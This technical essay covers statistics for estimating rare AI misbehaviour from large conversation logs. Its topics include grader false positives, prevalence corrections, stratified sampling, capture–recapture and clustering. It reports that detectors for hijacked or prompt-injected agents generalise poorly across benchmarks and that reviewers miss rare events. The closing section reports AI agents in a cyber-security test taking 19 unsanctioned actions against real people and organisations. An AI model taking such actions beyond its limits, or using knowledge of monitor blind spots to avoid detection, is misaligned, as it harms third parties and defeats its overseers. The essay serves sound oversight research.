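Another detector, which looked for telltale words and phrases in the full text of a run, had an AUROC of 0.999 and flagged none of the 825 harmless runs. By the rule of three, its false-positive rate could still be almost 0.4%. At a base rate of 3 in 100,000, its precision would then be about 0.6%. Its near-perfect AUROC also owed much to AgentDrift's use of a separate template for each category of run. On recorded runs from a different benchmark, AgentDojo, the detector's AUROC for attacks was 0.520, hardly better than chance.

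AlignmentCheck ranked the AgentDojo runs well with either language model, but its false-positive rate varied widely. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 3.8% of the harmless AgentDojo runs and 31.3% of the harmless AgentDrift runs. An analyst who measured the rate on one benchmark and assumed it would hold for the same grader on the other would have been wrong by a factor of about eight.

### Subtracting the false flags

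An analyst who knows the grader's error rates could try to subtract the false flags from the count without reading them. If p is the flagged share of the log, then

p = θs + (1 − θ)f

Solving for the rate gives

θ = (p − f) / (s + specificity − 1)

Specificity is 1 − f, the share of non-events that the grader correctly leaves unflagged. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating prevalence from imperfect tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language-model graders, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives an equivalent formula for a model's failure rate. In the running example it recovers the right answer:

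(0.001027 − 0.001) / (0.90 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.000027 / 0.899 = 0.00003

But this works only because the example gives the exact false-positive rate. The numerator is the difference between two nearly equal numbers, so a slight error in either one can be larger than the difference itself.

| Assumed false-positive rate | Corrected rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.097% | 6.3 |
| 0.099% | 4.1 |
| 0.100% | 3.0 |
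| 0.101% | 1.9 |
| 0.103% | −0.3 |

To be useful, the analyst's estimate of the false-positive rate would have to be accurate to about 1 in 100,000. With 95% confidence, that takes

1.96² × f(1 − f) / 0.00001² ≈ 38 million

non-events that someone has labelled correctly. Anyone who could label that many conversations wouldn't need the grader. A random sample of 38 million would contain about 1,150 events, enough to estimate the rate directly to within 6%. Getting it to within 1 in 100,000 by direct labelling would take only about 1.15 million labels. For a behaviour this rare, measuring the grader's mistakes is harder than measuring the behaviour.

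The log is also too short. Even if the analyst knew the false-positive rate exactly, the number of false flags in a million conversations would typically vary by about 32, more than the 27 true flags. The 95% interval for the corrected rate would be roughly 3 ± 7 per 100,000, which includes zero.

Errors in the sensitivity matter far less. If the true sensitivity were 0.80 and the analyst assumed 0.90, the estimate would be off by about a tenth. Lee and colleagues' variance formula shows why, since it multiplies the uncertainty about sensitivity by θ², which is tiny for a rare behaviour, and the uncertainty about specificity by (1 − θ)², which is almost 1. They advise collecting more labels of whichever kind contributes more uncertainty, which here means devoting nearly all the effort to non-events.

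*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator is small, which happens when the grader can barely distinguish events from non-events. The denominator in the running example is 0.899, large enough that an analyst who checked only for this problem would see no cause for concern.

Labelled sets are usually tiny by comparison. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the same correction to estimate how often different reviewers' points were similar. Its grader labelled 65,704 pairs, and the researchers measured the grader's errors on 164. The grader wrongly marked three of the 94 dissimilar pairs as similar, so its false-positive rate could plausibly be from about 0.7% to 9%. That range may be tolerable when similar pairs are common, but it is thousands of times as wide as the rate of a behaviour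 that occurs 3 times in 100,000 items.

### Sample sizes meant for common faults

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, give planning figures that look far more manageable. They used language models to scan records of agents taking benchmark tests for four kinds of flaw in the tests, such as broken tools or answers left where the agent could find them. People checked a selection of the results.

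They calculate that about 200 transcripts are enough to estimate a flaw's rate to within 5 percentage points if the rate is below 10%. That is a sensible sample size for deciding whether a benchmark is sound. But for a behaviour that occurs 3 times in 100,000, a margin of 5 points is more than 1,600 times the rate, and 200 transcripts would have less than a 1% chance of containing even one case.

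They also ask how many transcripts without a confirmed flaw are needed to rule out a rate above 5%. Their answer is about 75 if people do the grading, with an assumed sensitivity of 0.80, and about 120 for a scanner with a sensitivity of 0.50. Both figures follow from a small change to the rule of three. A missed event looks like a non-event, so the analyst sees events at a rate of sθ instead of θ, and the upper bound becomes

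3 / (s × n)

For the scanner, 3/(0.50 × 120) is 5%. Ruling out a rate above 3 in 100,000 with the same scanner would require 200,000 transcripts without a confirmed event.

This calculation assumes that people check every flag and remove all the false positives. Mohl and colleagues note that without such checks, no one could rule out rates lower than the false-positive rate. Checking is practical in the running example, where a person who spent a minute on each of the 1,027 flags would finish in about 17 hours. It is also a much better use of labels than trying to measure the false-positive rate.

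The checks leave the sensitivity unknown. The researchers estimate that measuring a sensitivity of around 0.85 to within 8.5 percentage points requires about 100 verified events. Finding that many would mean screening about 1,000 transcripts if the flaw appears in one in ten, or 3.3 million if it appears in 3 in 100,000. Even in their own study, which looked at fairly common flaws and oversampled flagged transcripts, they verified only 10 to 62 examples of each flaw. They estimated the sensitivity of the best scanner for tool failures at 0.74, with an interval from 0.42 to 1.00.

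Their results also show how strongly prevalence affects precision. When GPT-5.4 scanned for tasks that an agent could pass by guessing, its specificity was 0.86 and its precision was 0.62. When it scanned for tool failures, its specificity was slightly higher, at 0.89, but its precision was only 0.16. Judging by the reported figures, about 20% of the transcripts in the guessing test had the flaw, compared with about 3% in the tool-failure test. If tool failures had been as common as guessable tasks, the tool-failure scanner's precision would also have been about 0.62.

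If nobody has measured the sensitivity, a log with no flags gives no upper bound on the rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language-model judge that reported a failure rate of zero for a batch of conversations with an AI agent in commercial use. The paper argues that this result alone cannot limit the true rate without independent human labels. With a known sensitivity of 0.2, the modified rule would give a bound of 15/n. But the paper's figure of about 0.2 is the share of failure patterns that the judge caught, whereas the rule uses the share of individual events caught. A judge that always catches one pattern in five and always misses the others provides no evidence about how often the others occur, however many conversations it grades.

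### Combining a few human labels with many machine labels

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses human labels differently. People label a random sample from the log, the grader labels both that sample and the rest, and the analyst uses the disagreements in the sample to adjust the grader's total:

estimated rate = flagged share of the log − average of (grader's label − human label)

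Each label is 1 for an event and 0 for a non-event. The estimate is right on average even if the grader is bad, and the analyst doesn't need to estimate sensitivity or specificity separately. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with the Rogan–Gladen correction and proves that this method has smaller variance in large samples. It also gave better results in the paper's simulations.

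For rare events, this estimate can be worse than one that ignores the grader, even though it is better than Rogan–Gladen. If the log is very large and the human-labelled sample is much smaller, the formula of Chen and colleagues implies that the estimate in the running example has about 33 times the variance of one made from the human labels alone. Each false flag in the labelled sample adds noise, and false flags are 33 times as common as events.

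A refined version, called PPI++, avoids this by deciding how much weight to give the grader:

estimated rate = human-labelled rate + λ × (flagged share of the log − flagged share of the labelled sample)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the grader, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. In the running example, the best value is about 0.026, which is the grader's precision. At that value, the variance is 2.4% lower than with human labels alone. An analyst who needed 1.15 million human labels without the grader would need about 27,000 fewer with it.

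When events are rare, the method reduces the variance by a fraction roughly equal to the grader's sensitivity multiplied by its precision, so the base-rate problem affects this method too. With the same grader, the reduction would be 88% for a behaviour found in one item in ten and 43% for one found in one item in 1,000. The method would also become useful for a behaviour found in 3 items in 100,000 if the grader's false-positive rate fell to 1 in 100,000, which would make the reduction about 66%.

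Lee and colleagues still prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction because it can remain unbiased when the labelled set differs from the log. This matters for rare behaviours because a random labelled sample of ordinary size will probably contain no events, so analysts often have to collect or invent some. They can use these events to estimate sensitivity, but treating them as a random sample would bias prediction-powered inference.

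The advantage depends on the grader having the same error rates on both sets, and the hijacked-agent study gives good reason to doubt that. Some errors also come from misunderstanding a whole class of items. One benchmark that Mohl and colleagues examined simulates customer-service conversations. In one conversation, a service agent told a customer which order contained a tablet, and GPT-5.4 treated this as a leaked answer and gave it the highest severity score. GPT-5.4 repeatedly misread the format of these conversations. If the labelled set contained none of them, the correction would not account for any of the resulting false flags.

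Comparisons between models are vulnerable for the same reason. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that analysts can reuse one measurement of a grader's errors for several models only if the grader's error rates are the same for all of them. If a new model's writing style caused one extra false flag per 10,000 conversations, the corrected rate would rise by about 11 per 100,000, even though the model misbehaved no more often than before. That increase is nearly four times the true rate in the running example.

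### Reviewers miss more when events are scarce

All of these methods rely on human labels being correct. But people make mistakes, and they miss a larger share of events when the events are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have found it in searches of medical images and airport baggage.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses laboratory data in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous "blast" cells and harmless ones. When only 10% of the images showed blast cells, the students missed 51.1% of the blast cells on average.

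Taking a majority vote among seven students made the misses more frequent. Voting helps when each person is right more than half the time, because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. If each person is right with probability q, a majority of three is right with probability q³ + 3q²(1 − q), which is lower than q whenever q is below one half. At 10% prevalence, the average student correctly identified just under half of the blast cells.

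The researchers then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, an app where users compete for prizes by labelling medical images. In every group, 20% of the unlabelled images showed blast cells. The app also mixes in images with known answers, which it uses to give feedback and score users. The researchers varied how many of these showed blast cells, with 20% for some groups and 50% for others.

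Users who saw blast cells in 20% of the feedback images missed roughly 35–40% of those in the unlabelled images and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the harmless ones. Users given balanced feedback missed fewer but raised more false alarms. Blast cells were equally hard to find in every group's unlabelled images, so the difference came from what users had learned from the feedback to expect. A team reviewing flagged conversations could similarly mix known events into the queue, as long as it left them out of the final count.

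It also helped to ask some users for the probability that a cell was a blast cell, instead of a yes or no. The researchers used the images with known answers to correct each user's tendency to guess too low or too high, averaged nine corrected judgements per image, and then corrected the average in the same way. When 20% of the cells in the feedback were blast cells, this reduced misses to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%. Correcting only the individual users' judgements had raised misses to 58%.

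At 20% prevalence, a grader with those final error rates would have a precision of 88%. If it read the log with thirty events directly, only one flag in 1,100 would be true. If it read only the 1,027 conversations that the automated grader had already flagged, it would confirm about 25 of the 27 true flags and 30 of the 1,000 false ones, so more than half of the confirmed events would still be false. The assumption that human review removes every false positive therefore requires reviewers much more reliable than this grader, or further checks on everything they confirm.

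It is uncertain how far these results apply to model logs. The participants were students and app users looking at cells. Trained reviewers reading conversations may do better or worse. Neither study tested a prevalence as low as the 2.6% in the example's review queue. If the reviewers of that queue missed events as often as the students did at 10% prevalence, the automated grader and the reviewers together would have a sensitivity of about 0.44. A sample of 10,000 conversations with no confirmed events would then give an upper bound on the event rate of 6.8 in 10,000 instead of 3 in 10,000.

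## Choosing which items to read

An analyst with a log of a million conversations has time to read perhaps one in a hundred carefully. How much they learn depends on which ones they read. In the arithmetic here, a careful reader's label counts as correct, although the blood-cell studies show that people looking for rare events make mistakes too.

### Every flag, then a sample of the rest

An obvious plan is to read every conversation that the grader flagged, then a random sample of the others. In the log with thirty events, the analyst reads about 1,027 flagged conversations and confirms 27 events. The other three are among the 998,973 unflagged conversations. If the analyst reads 10,000 of these at random, there is a 97% chance that all are clean. In that case, the rule of three puts the rate among unflagged conversations below 3 in 10,000, which still allows about 300 missed events.

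The analyst can conclude that the log holds between 27 and about 327 events, and that the grader caught at least 8% of them. Almost all of the uncertainty is about how many events the grader missed, even though the analyst read ten times as many unflagged conversations as flagged ones.

A simple random sample of the same size, 11,027 conversations, would have only a 28% chance of containing an event. If it contained none, the upper limit on the log's total would be about 272. The two-stage plan therefore doesn't lower the upper limit, but it finds 27 real cases, which can be studied and which set a lower limit on the total. Reducing the upper limit on missed events from 300 to 30 would require reading about 100,000 unflagged conversations and finding no events, which would take more than 200 working days at one conversation a minute.

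Online platforms face the same imbalance when they audit automated moderation. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires them to report its "accuracy". Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) argue in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that this should mean precision and recall. They built a ten-keyword filter for a public collection of 1.7 million comments from news sites. It classified nearly 95% of the comments correctly but removed only a third of the toxic ones. An auditor can estimate such a filter's precision by reading a random sample of removed comments, but has to search everything it left up for toxic comments to estimate its recall.

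### Spending more readings where events are likelier

If the grader flags conversations that score above a threshold, the analyst can use the scores to divide the log into groups, called strata, and read a random sample from each. Suppose 20,000 of the unflagged conversations scored just below the threshold, and two of the three missed events are among them.

Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, gives the division of readings that minimises the variance of the estimated total. The number of readings in each stratum should be proportional to

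N × √[p(1 − p)]

where N is the number of conversations in the stratum and p is the rate of events there. With 11,027 readings to spend, the rule assigns 1,338 to the flags. That is more than there are, so the analyst reads them all and divides the other 10,000 readings between the two unflagged strata.

| Stratum | Conversations | Events | Readings in proportion to size | Readings under Neyman allocation |
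|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,027 | 27 | all | all |
| Near misses | 20,000 | 2 | 200 | 1,682 |
| Low scores | 978,973 | 1 | 9,800 | 8,318 |

A near miss is about 98 times as likely as a low-score conversation to be an event, but the analyst should sample near misses only about ten times as densely, because the sampling rate grows with the square root of that likelihood. Most of the conversations read will still have low scores, because that stratum is so large.

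The estimated total has a standard deviation of 52 events when the items read are a random sample of the whole log. Reading every flagged item and a random sample of the rest reduces it to 17, and Neyman allocation reduces it to 12. This last reduction cuts the variance by more than half, about as much as doubling the number of unflagged items read would. Even then, the standard deviation is four times the number of missed events.

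Tilting the sample also raises the upper limit on missed events, from about 300 to about 350, if the analyst finds no events in either unflagged stratum. The limit rises because all the missed events could be in low-scoring conversations, and the analyst has read fewer of those. Tilting reduces the variance only if the scores are informative, but the upper limit has to hold even if they aren't.

Neyman allocation also requires the rate in each stratum, which the analyst doesn't know. Wei and colleagues suggest reading a small pilot sample from every stratum first. They tested this on comments that the keyword filter had left up, 4.1% of which were toxic. The best designs saved up to half the labels that random sampling needed, while the worst saved none. A pilot would help much less in the running example. One hundred items read from each unflagged stratum would almost certainly all be clean,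 so the two strata would look alike and the analyst would sample them in proportion to size.

Their advice to divide the scores into equally large groups also suits common problems better than rare ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* also uses equally large groups, divided by the judge's confidence. If the analyst divided the running example's log into ten such groups by score, the top group would mix the 1,027 flagged conversations with about 99,000 others. Its event rate would be at most 0.03%, compared with 2.6% among the flagged conversations. For rare events, the cuts need to be close together at the top of the score range.

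Past data can replace a pilot, but relying on it can leave violations undetected. In *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, an account of how YouTube samples videos, Liu (2019) points out that a group with no violations in past samples gets an estimated rate of zero. An analyst who followed the formula literally would never sample that group again, and so would never discover that the estimate was wrong.

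### One event can stand for hundreds

Once the sampling is uneven, the analyst can no longer estimate the total by multiplying the number of events found by a single factor. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator corrects for this by giving each event a weight:

estimated total = sum of 1/π over the events found

Here π is the probability that the design selects that conversation. The analyst reads every flagged conversation, so each event found there counts as one. A near miss has a 1,682 in 20,000 chance of selection, so an event found there counts as 11.9. An event found among the low scores counts as 117.7.

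The estimator is unbiased, which means its average over all the samples the design could produce is the true total, 30, even though no individual sample gives 30.

| Events found outside the flags | Chance | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 27 |
| One near miss | 15% | 39 |
| Two near misses | 0.7% | 51 |
| The low-score event, with or without near misses | 0.8% | 145 or more |

Most samples give an estimate that is slightly too low, and a few give one that is much too high. In the last row, one conversation contributes 118 of the estimated 145 events. If the analyst had read only 1,000 low-score conversations, that conversation would count as 979 events and push the estimate above 1,000. The calculation would be correct, but few readers should trust the estimate without knowing that nearly all of it comes from one conversation.

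Mistaken labels are weighted in the same way as correct ones. If a reader wrongly confirmed one low-score conversation in 1,000, the 8,318 readings in that stratum would produce about eight false events and add roughly 980 to the estimated total. A second reader should therefore check the conversations with the largest weights first.

The usual formula for the standard error (the estimated standard deviation) does little to reveal these problems. When the sample from a stratum contains no events, the formula gives that stratum zero variance, so the estimate looks most certain when the sample has missed something. In one of Liu's simulations with 1,000 readings, samples with no violations in the low-risk group gave standard errors that were 40% too small on average. Reading less of that group makes such samples more common. Liu got better results from a stratified version of the Wilson interval,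 while intervals based on the normal distribution performed poorly until the sample reached about 100,000 items.

Liu also describes defensive importance sampling, which limits the weights. The analyst draws a share λ of the sample from the whole population without the tilt and the rest with the tilt. No item can then weigh more than 1/λ times what it would in a plain random sample, which is five times when λ is 0.2. This also ensures that the analyst keeps reading some items from every stratum, including those that looked safe in past data.

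### How online platforms measure violating content

Social media companies have used designs like these for years to estimate how much harmful content their users see. Meta defines prevalence as the share of content views, rather than posts, that showed content that broke its rules. Its staff label a sample of views from Facebook and Instagram. For some kinds of violation, they sample more heavily from places where violations are more likely, such as Groups if violations are more common there than in the main feed. When the sample contains too few violations to estimate prevalence, Meta publishes only an upper limit. It separately estimates the precision of its flagging by reviewing a sample of the content it has acted on.

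YouTube publishes a similar figure, the Violative View Rate, which it estimates by having reviewers judge a sample of views, according to Google's *Transparency Report*. Liu reports that when YouTube sampled more heavily from videos with high classifier scores, the sample contained more than three times as many violating videos and the confidence interval became over 30% narrower. Narrowing the interval by 30% without changing the sampling method would take about twice as many readings. The gain was smaller than that from tripling the sample because the violations no longer had equal weight in the estimate.

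Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that the image-sharing site Pinterest has run daily for over a year. A classifier gives each post a risk score s, and the chance of sampling the post is roughly proportional to

views × s^γ

If γ is 0, the score has no effect on the sample, and larger values increase the share of risky posts in it. A small added constant gives every post some chance of selection. A language model then labels the sample, typically 10,000 to 100,000 posts a day for each policy. With γ at 1, samples for three policies contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone.

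The researchers also tested the design on simulated data in which violations made up 0.48% of views. Raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the interval by about 46%, a larger reduction than tripling the number of labels would give. At γ = 4, violations rose to 20% of the sample, some 40 times their share with no tilt. But the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1, and about 1.6 times as wide as with no tilt. A handful of posts with very large weights dominated every estimate. Dobi and colleagues recommend the smallest tilt that finds enough violations.

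A worse classifier did less damage than too much tilt. Making the simulated scores much less informative widened the intervals by up to 63%, but the estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average. The corrected estimate doesn't depend on the scores being right, since they only determine which posts the labeller sees. However, the event rate in these simulations was about 160 times that of the running example. At the running example's rate, an analyst would often find no events in the low-score strata, and the calculated intervals would be too narrow.

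Even with good sampling, an estimate can shift because reviewers change how they label items. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the estimated prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the apparent rise to better reviewer training and changes in how reviewers work. The published ranges cover only sampling error, so a change in labelling could move the estimate well outside them.

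Pinterest also runs many experiments that compare versions of its service. *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing* (2026) explains that labelling a separate sample for every version would cost too much. Dobi and colleagues instead describe using one labelled sample to learn how often each score corresponds to a violation, then applying those rates to unlabelled logs. Someone comparing two AI models could do the same, as long as a given score corresponded to the same violation rate in both.

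### Designs tried on language models

Uneven sampling is useful when an analyst can label only a small share of the items. Williams and colleagues sampled about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations uniformly because a language model did the labelling. Uniform sampling avoids large weights, but the resulting rates include the model's mistakes. An analyst who wanted people to check those labels would still have to choose which ones.

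Benchmark tests provide some evidence that sampling some items more heavily than others can reduce the number of labels needed. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimated a model's error rate from a small number of labelled answers. They had a smaller model answer every question ten times, grouped the questions by how much its answers varied in meaning, and used how often those answers agreed to estimate how many labels each group needed. On average, this method matched the precision of uniform sampling with 22.9% fewer labels.

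Methods that gave each question its own weight did no better than uniform sampling. The smaller model was sometimes confident about questions that the larger one was uncertain about. Those questions were unlikely to be selected, so the few that entered the sample had huge weights. The successful design avoided this by staying close to uniform sampling. It added 0.75 to each group's estimated standard deviation, which can't exceed 0.5, so it never sampled one group more than 1.7 times as densely as another. For near misses in the running example, the ideal ratio is about ten. A saving of 22.9% on benchmarks, where wrong answers are common, is therefore a poor guide to what sampling could save when measuring rare misbehaviour.

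*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) considers when people should review a larger share of some groups of machine-labelled items than of others. This saves the most reviewing when the language model predicts human ratings well in one group and badly in another, and the predictable group is large. A log of mostly harmless conversations should fit that description if the grader's low scores are reliable.

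Some studies select items in ways that don't support an estimate for the whole population. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), a person labelled 644 chatbot replies for signs that they might cause psychological harm. The researchers chose the replies to include enough positive cases. A language-model judge agreed with 92.4% of the person's 2,959 labels. The paper states that this figure describes the targeted sample and not the judge's accuracy on the population. To estimate that accuracy from the sample, an analyst would need to know each reply's chance of selection.

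Nobody knows how likely a given conversation is to draw user feedback. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found that potentially disempowering conversations became more common over a year of feedback on Claude, but they caution that the mix of people sending feedback may have changed. At Pinterest, measured prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, which also suggests that complaints are a poor substitute for sampling.

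### Estimating the misses from two graders

Capture–recapture is a way to estimate the number of missed events without reading thousands of unflagged conversations. Ecologists use it to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and count how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. For a log, the two catches are the events found by two graders, after a careful reader has removed the false flags.

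Suppose that the original grader finds 27 events, a second grader finds 20, and 18 of these are the same. The first grader caught 18 of the second grader's 20 events, or 90%. If it caught 90% of all events, the total is

27 × 20 / 18 = 30

The two graders found 29 different events. Only the first grader found 9 of them, only the second found 2, and both found the other 18. These counts give an estimate of one event that both graders missed. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) describes the equivalent method for two inspectors looking for defects.

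The standard formula gives this estimate a standard error of about 1.3 events, compared with 12 for the stratified sample. The analyst gets that precision by assuming that the graders miss events independently, meaning that an event one grader misses is no harder than average for the other to find.

If both graders tend to miss the same hard cases, the estimate is too low. Suppose that 20 of the 30 events are obvious and 10 are subtle, and that each grader independently catches 95% of the obvious events and 20% of the subtle ones. Each finds 21 events on average, and they share about 18.5. The formula gives 21 × 21 / 18.5, or about 24. Under the formula, a large overlap implies that the graders have found nearly everything, but here they overlap mainly because both find the obvious events. Adding a thousand events that neither grader could recognise to the log would change neither the three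 counts nor the estimate.

The estimate can also be too high if the analyst designed the second grader to catch what the first one misses, because the overlap will then be unusually small. When both graders are language models, shared misses are the more likely problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) notes that such judges share training data, model families and later stages of training.

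Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often AI judges make the same mistakes. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their mistakes were independent. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, and the panel carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators chose, and the sample deliberately included items on which they disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. The task did not involve misbehaviour, so the correlation may differ for safety graders.

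The effect of a correlation of 0.39 would depend on the graders' sensitivity. If one grader catches 90% of the events and the other two-thirds, as in the running example, they would both catch nearly 20 events instead of 18, and the estimate would be 27.5 instead of 30. The estimate would be 28% too low if each grader catches half the events, and 61% too low if each catches a fifth. Capture–recapture is thus least reliable when the graders miss the most events, which is when an analyst most needs the estimate.

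## Clusters, drift and repeated looks

Items in a log may not be independent, much as the AI judges in Kohli's study repeated one another's mistakes. An agent may carry one misunderstanding through a whole run, and a hundred test prompts may all come from one template. An analyst learns less from ten thousand related replies than from the same number of unrelated ones.

The rule of three also assumes that the rate is constant and that the analyst checks the data only once. But developers who monitor a deployed model check many behaviours every week, while the traffic changes.

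### How much correlated items are worth

The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures how alike the items in one group are. It is the share of total variance that comes from differences between groups. If ρ is 0, two items from the same group are no more alike than two from different groups, and if ρ is 1, all items in a group are the same. For a rare behaviour, if one item in a group is an event, each of the others is an event with a probability of about ρ.

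For groups of m items, the variance of an estimated rate grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

In the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, the 1 represents the variance that independent items would have. Each item also has m − 1 other items in its group, and each of these adds a covariance of ρ times that variance. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent items that would provide as much information.

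For a log of 1,000,000 replies in 50,000 groups of 20, with ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The log is therefore equivalent to about 345,000 independent replies, and confidence intervals should be about 1.7 times (the square root of 2.9) as wide as if the replies were independent. Collecting more replies from the same groups would help very little, because the effective size of one group can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is ten replies.

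That ceiling is very low when the items are nearly copies. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that when language models rated the same item ten times, the ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones on one benchmark.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) brought this correction to language-model evaluations. Many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage, or translate one question into several languages. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for how much scores within each group rise and fall together. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the test is about as precise as one with 1,030 independent questions. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, and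 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, implements these methods.

In later work, the size of the correction varies widely. *Who Gets Named* (2026) studied whom language models name in their answers. In groups of 20 answers to the same prompt, ρ was 0.258, so 2,400 answers gave only as much information as 407 independent ones. Very large groups can require a large correction even when ρ is close to zero. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared nine pairs of models on a benchmark with about 859 questions per subject. The median ρ was 0.001, but the design effect had a median of 1.88 and was 31.5 for one pair. If one business customer supplies a tenth of the traffic in a log, that customer's group is much larger than these groups of questions.

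Sometimes the correction is unnecessary. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined people's preferences between chatbot replies on the Arena website, where users seldom submit the same prompt, and found that clustering by prompt made almost no difference. An analyst therefore has to measure ρ for the grouping that matters.

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested whether earlier data can supply it. One experiment used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems made by filling templates with different details. A model's score typically varied by 2.7 percentage points between draws of 100 problems from 100 templates, and by 9.2 points when the 100 problems were ten variants of each of ten templates. The ordinary 95% interval was equally narrow in both cases, so with ten templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

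A common fix is to resample whole groups from the test and see how much the score changes. In Qiu's experiments, this raised coverage to 85% with ten templates. Resampling failed on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects. For tests of 40 tasks, the resampled intervals contained the true score 53% of the time when the tasks came from two projects, and never when they came from one, because data from one project contain no information about how projects differ. Widening the ordinary intervals with a value of ρ from other questions or earlier models brought coverage to 93–98%. Bowyer and colleagues had found a similar weakness in small clustered tests, where only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage.

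### A clean log made of groups

Kaur points out that clustering always raises the chance of seeing no events. If events come in bunches, fewer groups contain one, so a sample is more likely to miss them all, and the rule of three gives too low an upper bound on the event rate.

Calculating the correct bound requires a model of how events cluster. The usual choice is the beta-binomial distribution. Each group has its own event rate, drawn from a beta distribution, and items within the group are independent at that rate. *Overdispersed and Markovian Children* (2026) fits this distribution to the number of girls in families. The chance of a girl averages 48.4% but varies between families with a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points. This variation is large enough that the beta-binomial fits the counts far better than a single rate shared by all families. Statisticians call this extra variation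 overdispersion.

For the 50,000 groups of 20, all of them clean, the 95% upper bound depends on the assumption about clustering.

| Assumption | Upper bound per million replies |
|---|---|
| All replies independent | 3.0 |
| Beta-binomial with ρ = 0.1 | 5.5 |
| 3 divided by the effective sample size | 8.7 |
| Whole groups are events or non-events (ρ = 1) | 60 |

Kaur advises against putting the effective sample size into a formula meant for independent items, because the design effect describes variance, not the chance of a clean result. In this example, the shortcut is conservative. If ρ is 0.1, the groups that contain events can average at most about 2.9 events each, so dividing the sample by 2.9 allows for the worst possible arrangement. Under the beta-binomial, many events are alone in their groups, so a clean log is less likely to occur by luck.

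The larger difficulty is that the analyst can't estimate ρ, which measures how strongly events cluster, from a log with no events. The analyst has to take ρ from an earlier model or a more common behaviour and assume that the rare behaviour clusters to the same degree. Alternatively, the analyst can count groups that contain an event. If 50,000 independent groups contain none, the rate of such groups is at most about 6 in 100,000, whatever the value of ρ.

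Counts per week need a different model, because they have no fixed number of items to be a share of. The Poisson distribution forces the variance of such counts to equal their mean. If the underlying rate itself moves from week to week, the variance is larger, and the negative binomial distribution allows for that. It is a Poisson distribution whose mean varies according to a gamma distribution:

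variance = μ + (cμ)²

Here μ is the average weekly count and c is the standard deviation of the underlying rate, as a share of its average. If μ is 10 and c is 30%, the variance is 10 + 9 = 19. An analyst can check for this extra variation by dividing the variance of past weekly counts by their mean. A ratio well above 1 over many weeks means Poisson limits will be too narrow.

### Whether nineteen actions are nineteen events

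Using the design effect requires first deciding what to count. Kaur discusses a disclosure about Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. Testers sampled five replies to each of 328 prompts, and four prompts produced at least one reply more harmful than a standard refusal. The rate per prompt can be estimated at 1.2%, but the rate per reply cannot be estimated because the disclosure does not give the number of harmful replies among the 1,640. Kaur also warns that an expert's hundred successive attempts to break a model's safeguards should be counted as one trial, not a hundred, if each attempt builds on the last.

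Two incidents from July 2026 show how much depends on this choice. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a test of how well AI agents could solve a cyber-security challenge. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across 10 of the 122 runs.

The rate per run is 8.2%, with an exact 95% interval from 4.0% to 14.6% if the runs are independent. But that average mixes seven models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs. For Mythos 5 alone, the rate is 21%, with an interval from 10% to 36%.

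AISI writes that the 19 cases "were not separate incidents". Most came from one sustained line of activity by one agent. Some later agents used things that an earlier one had left behind, so the runs were not fully independent either.

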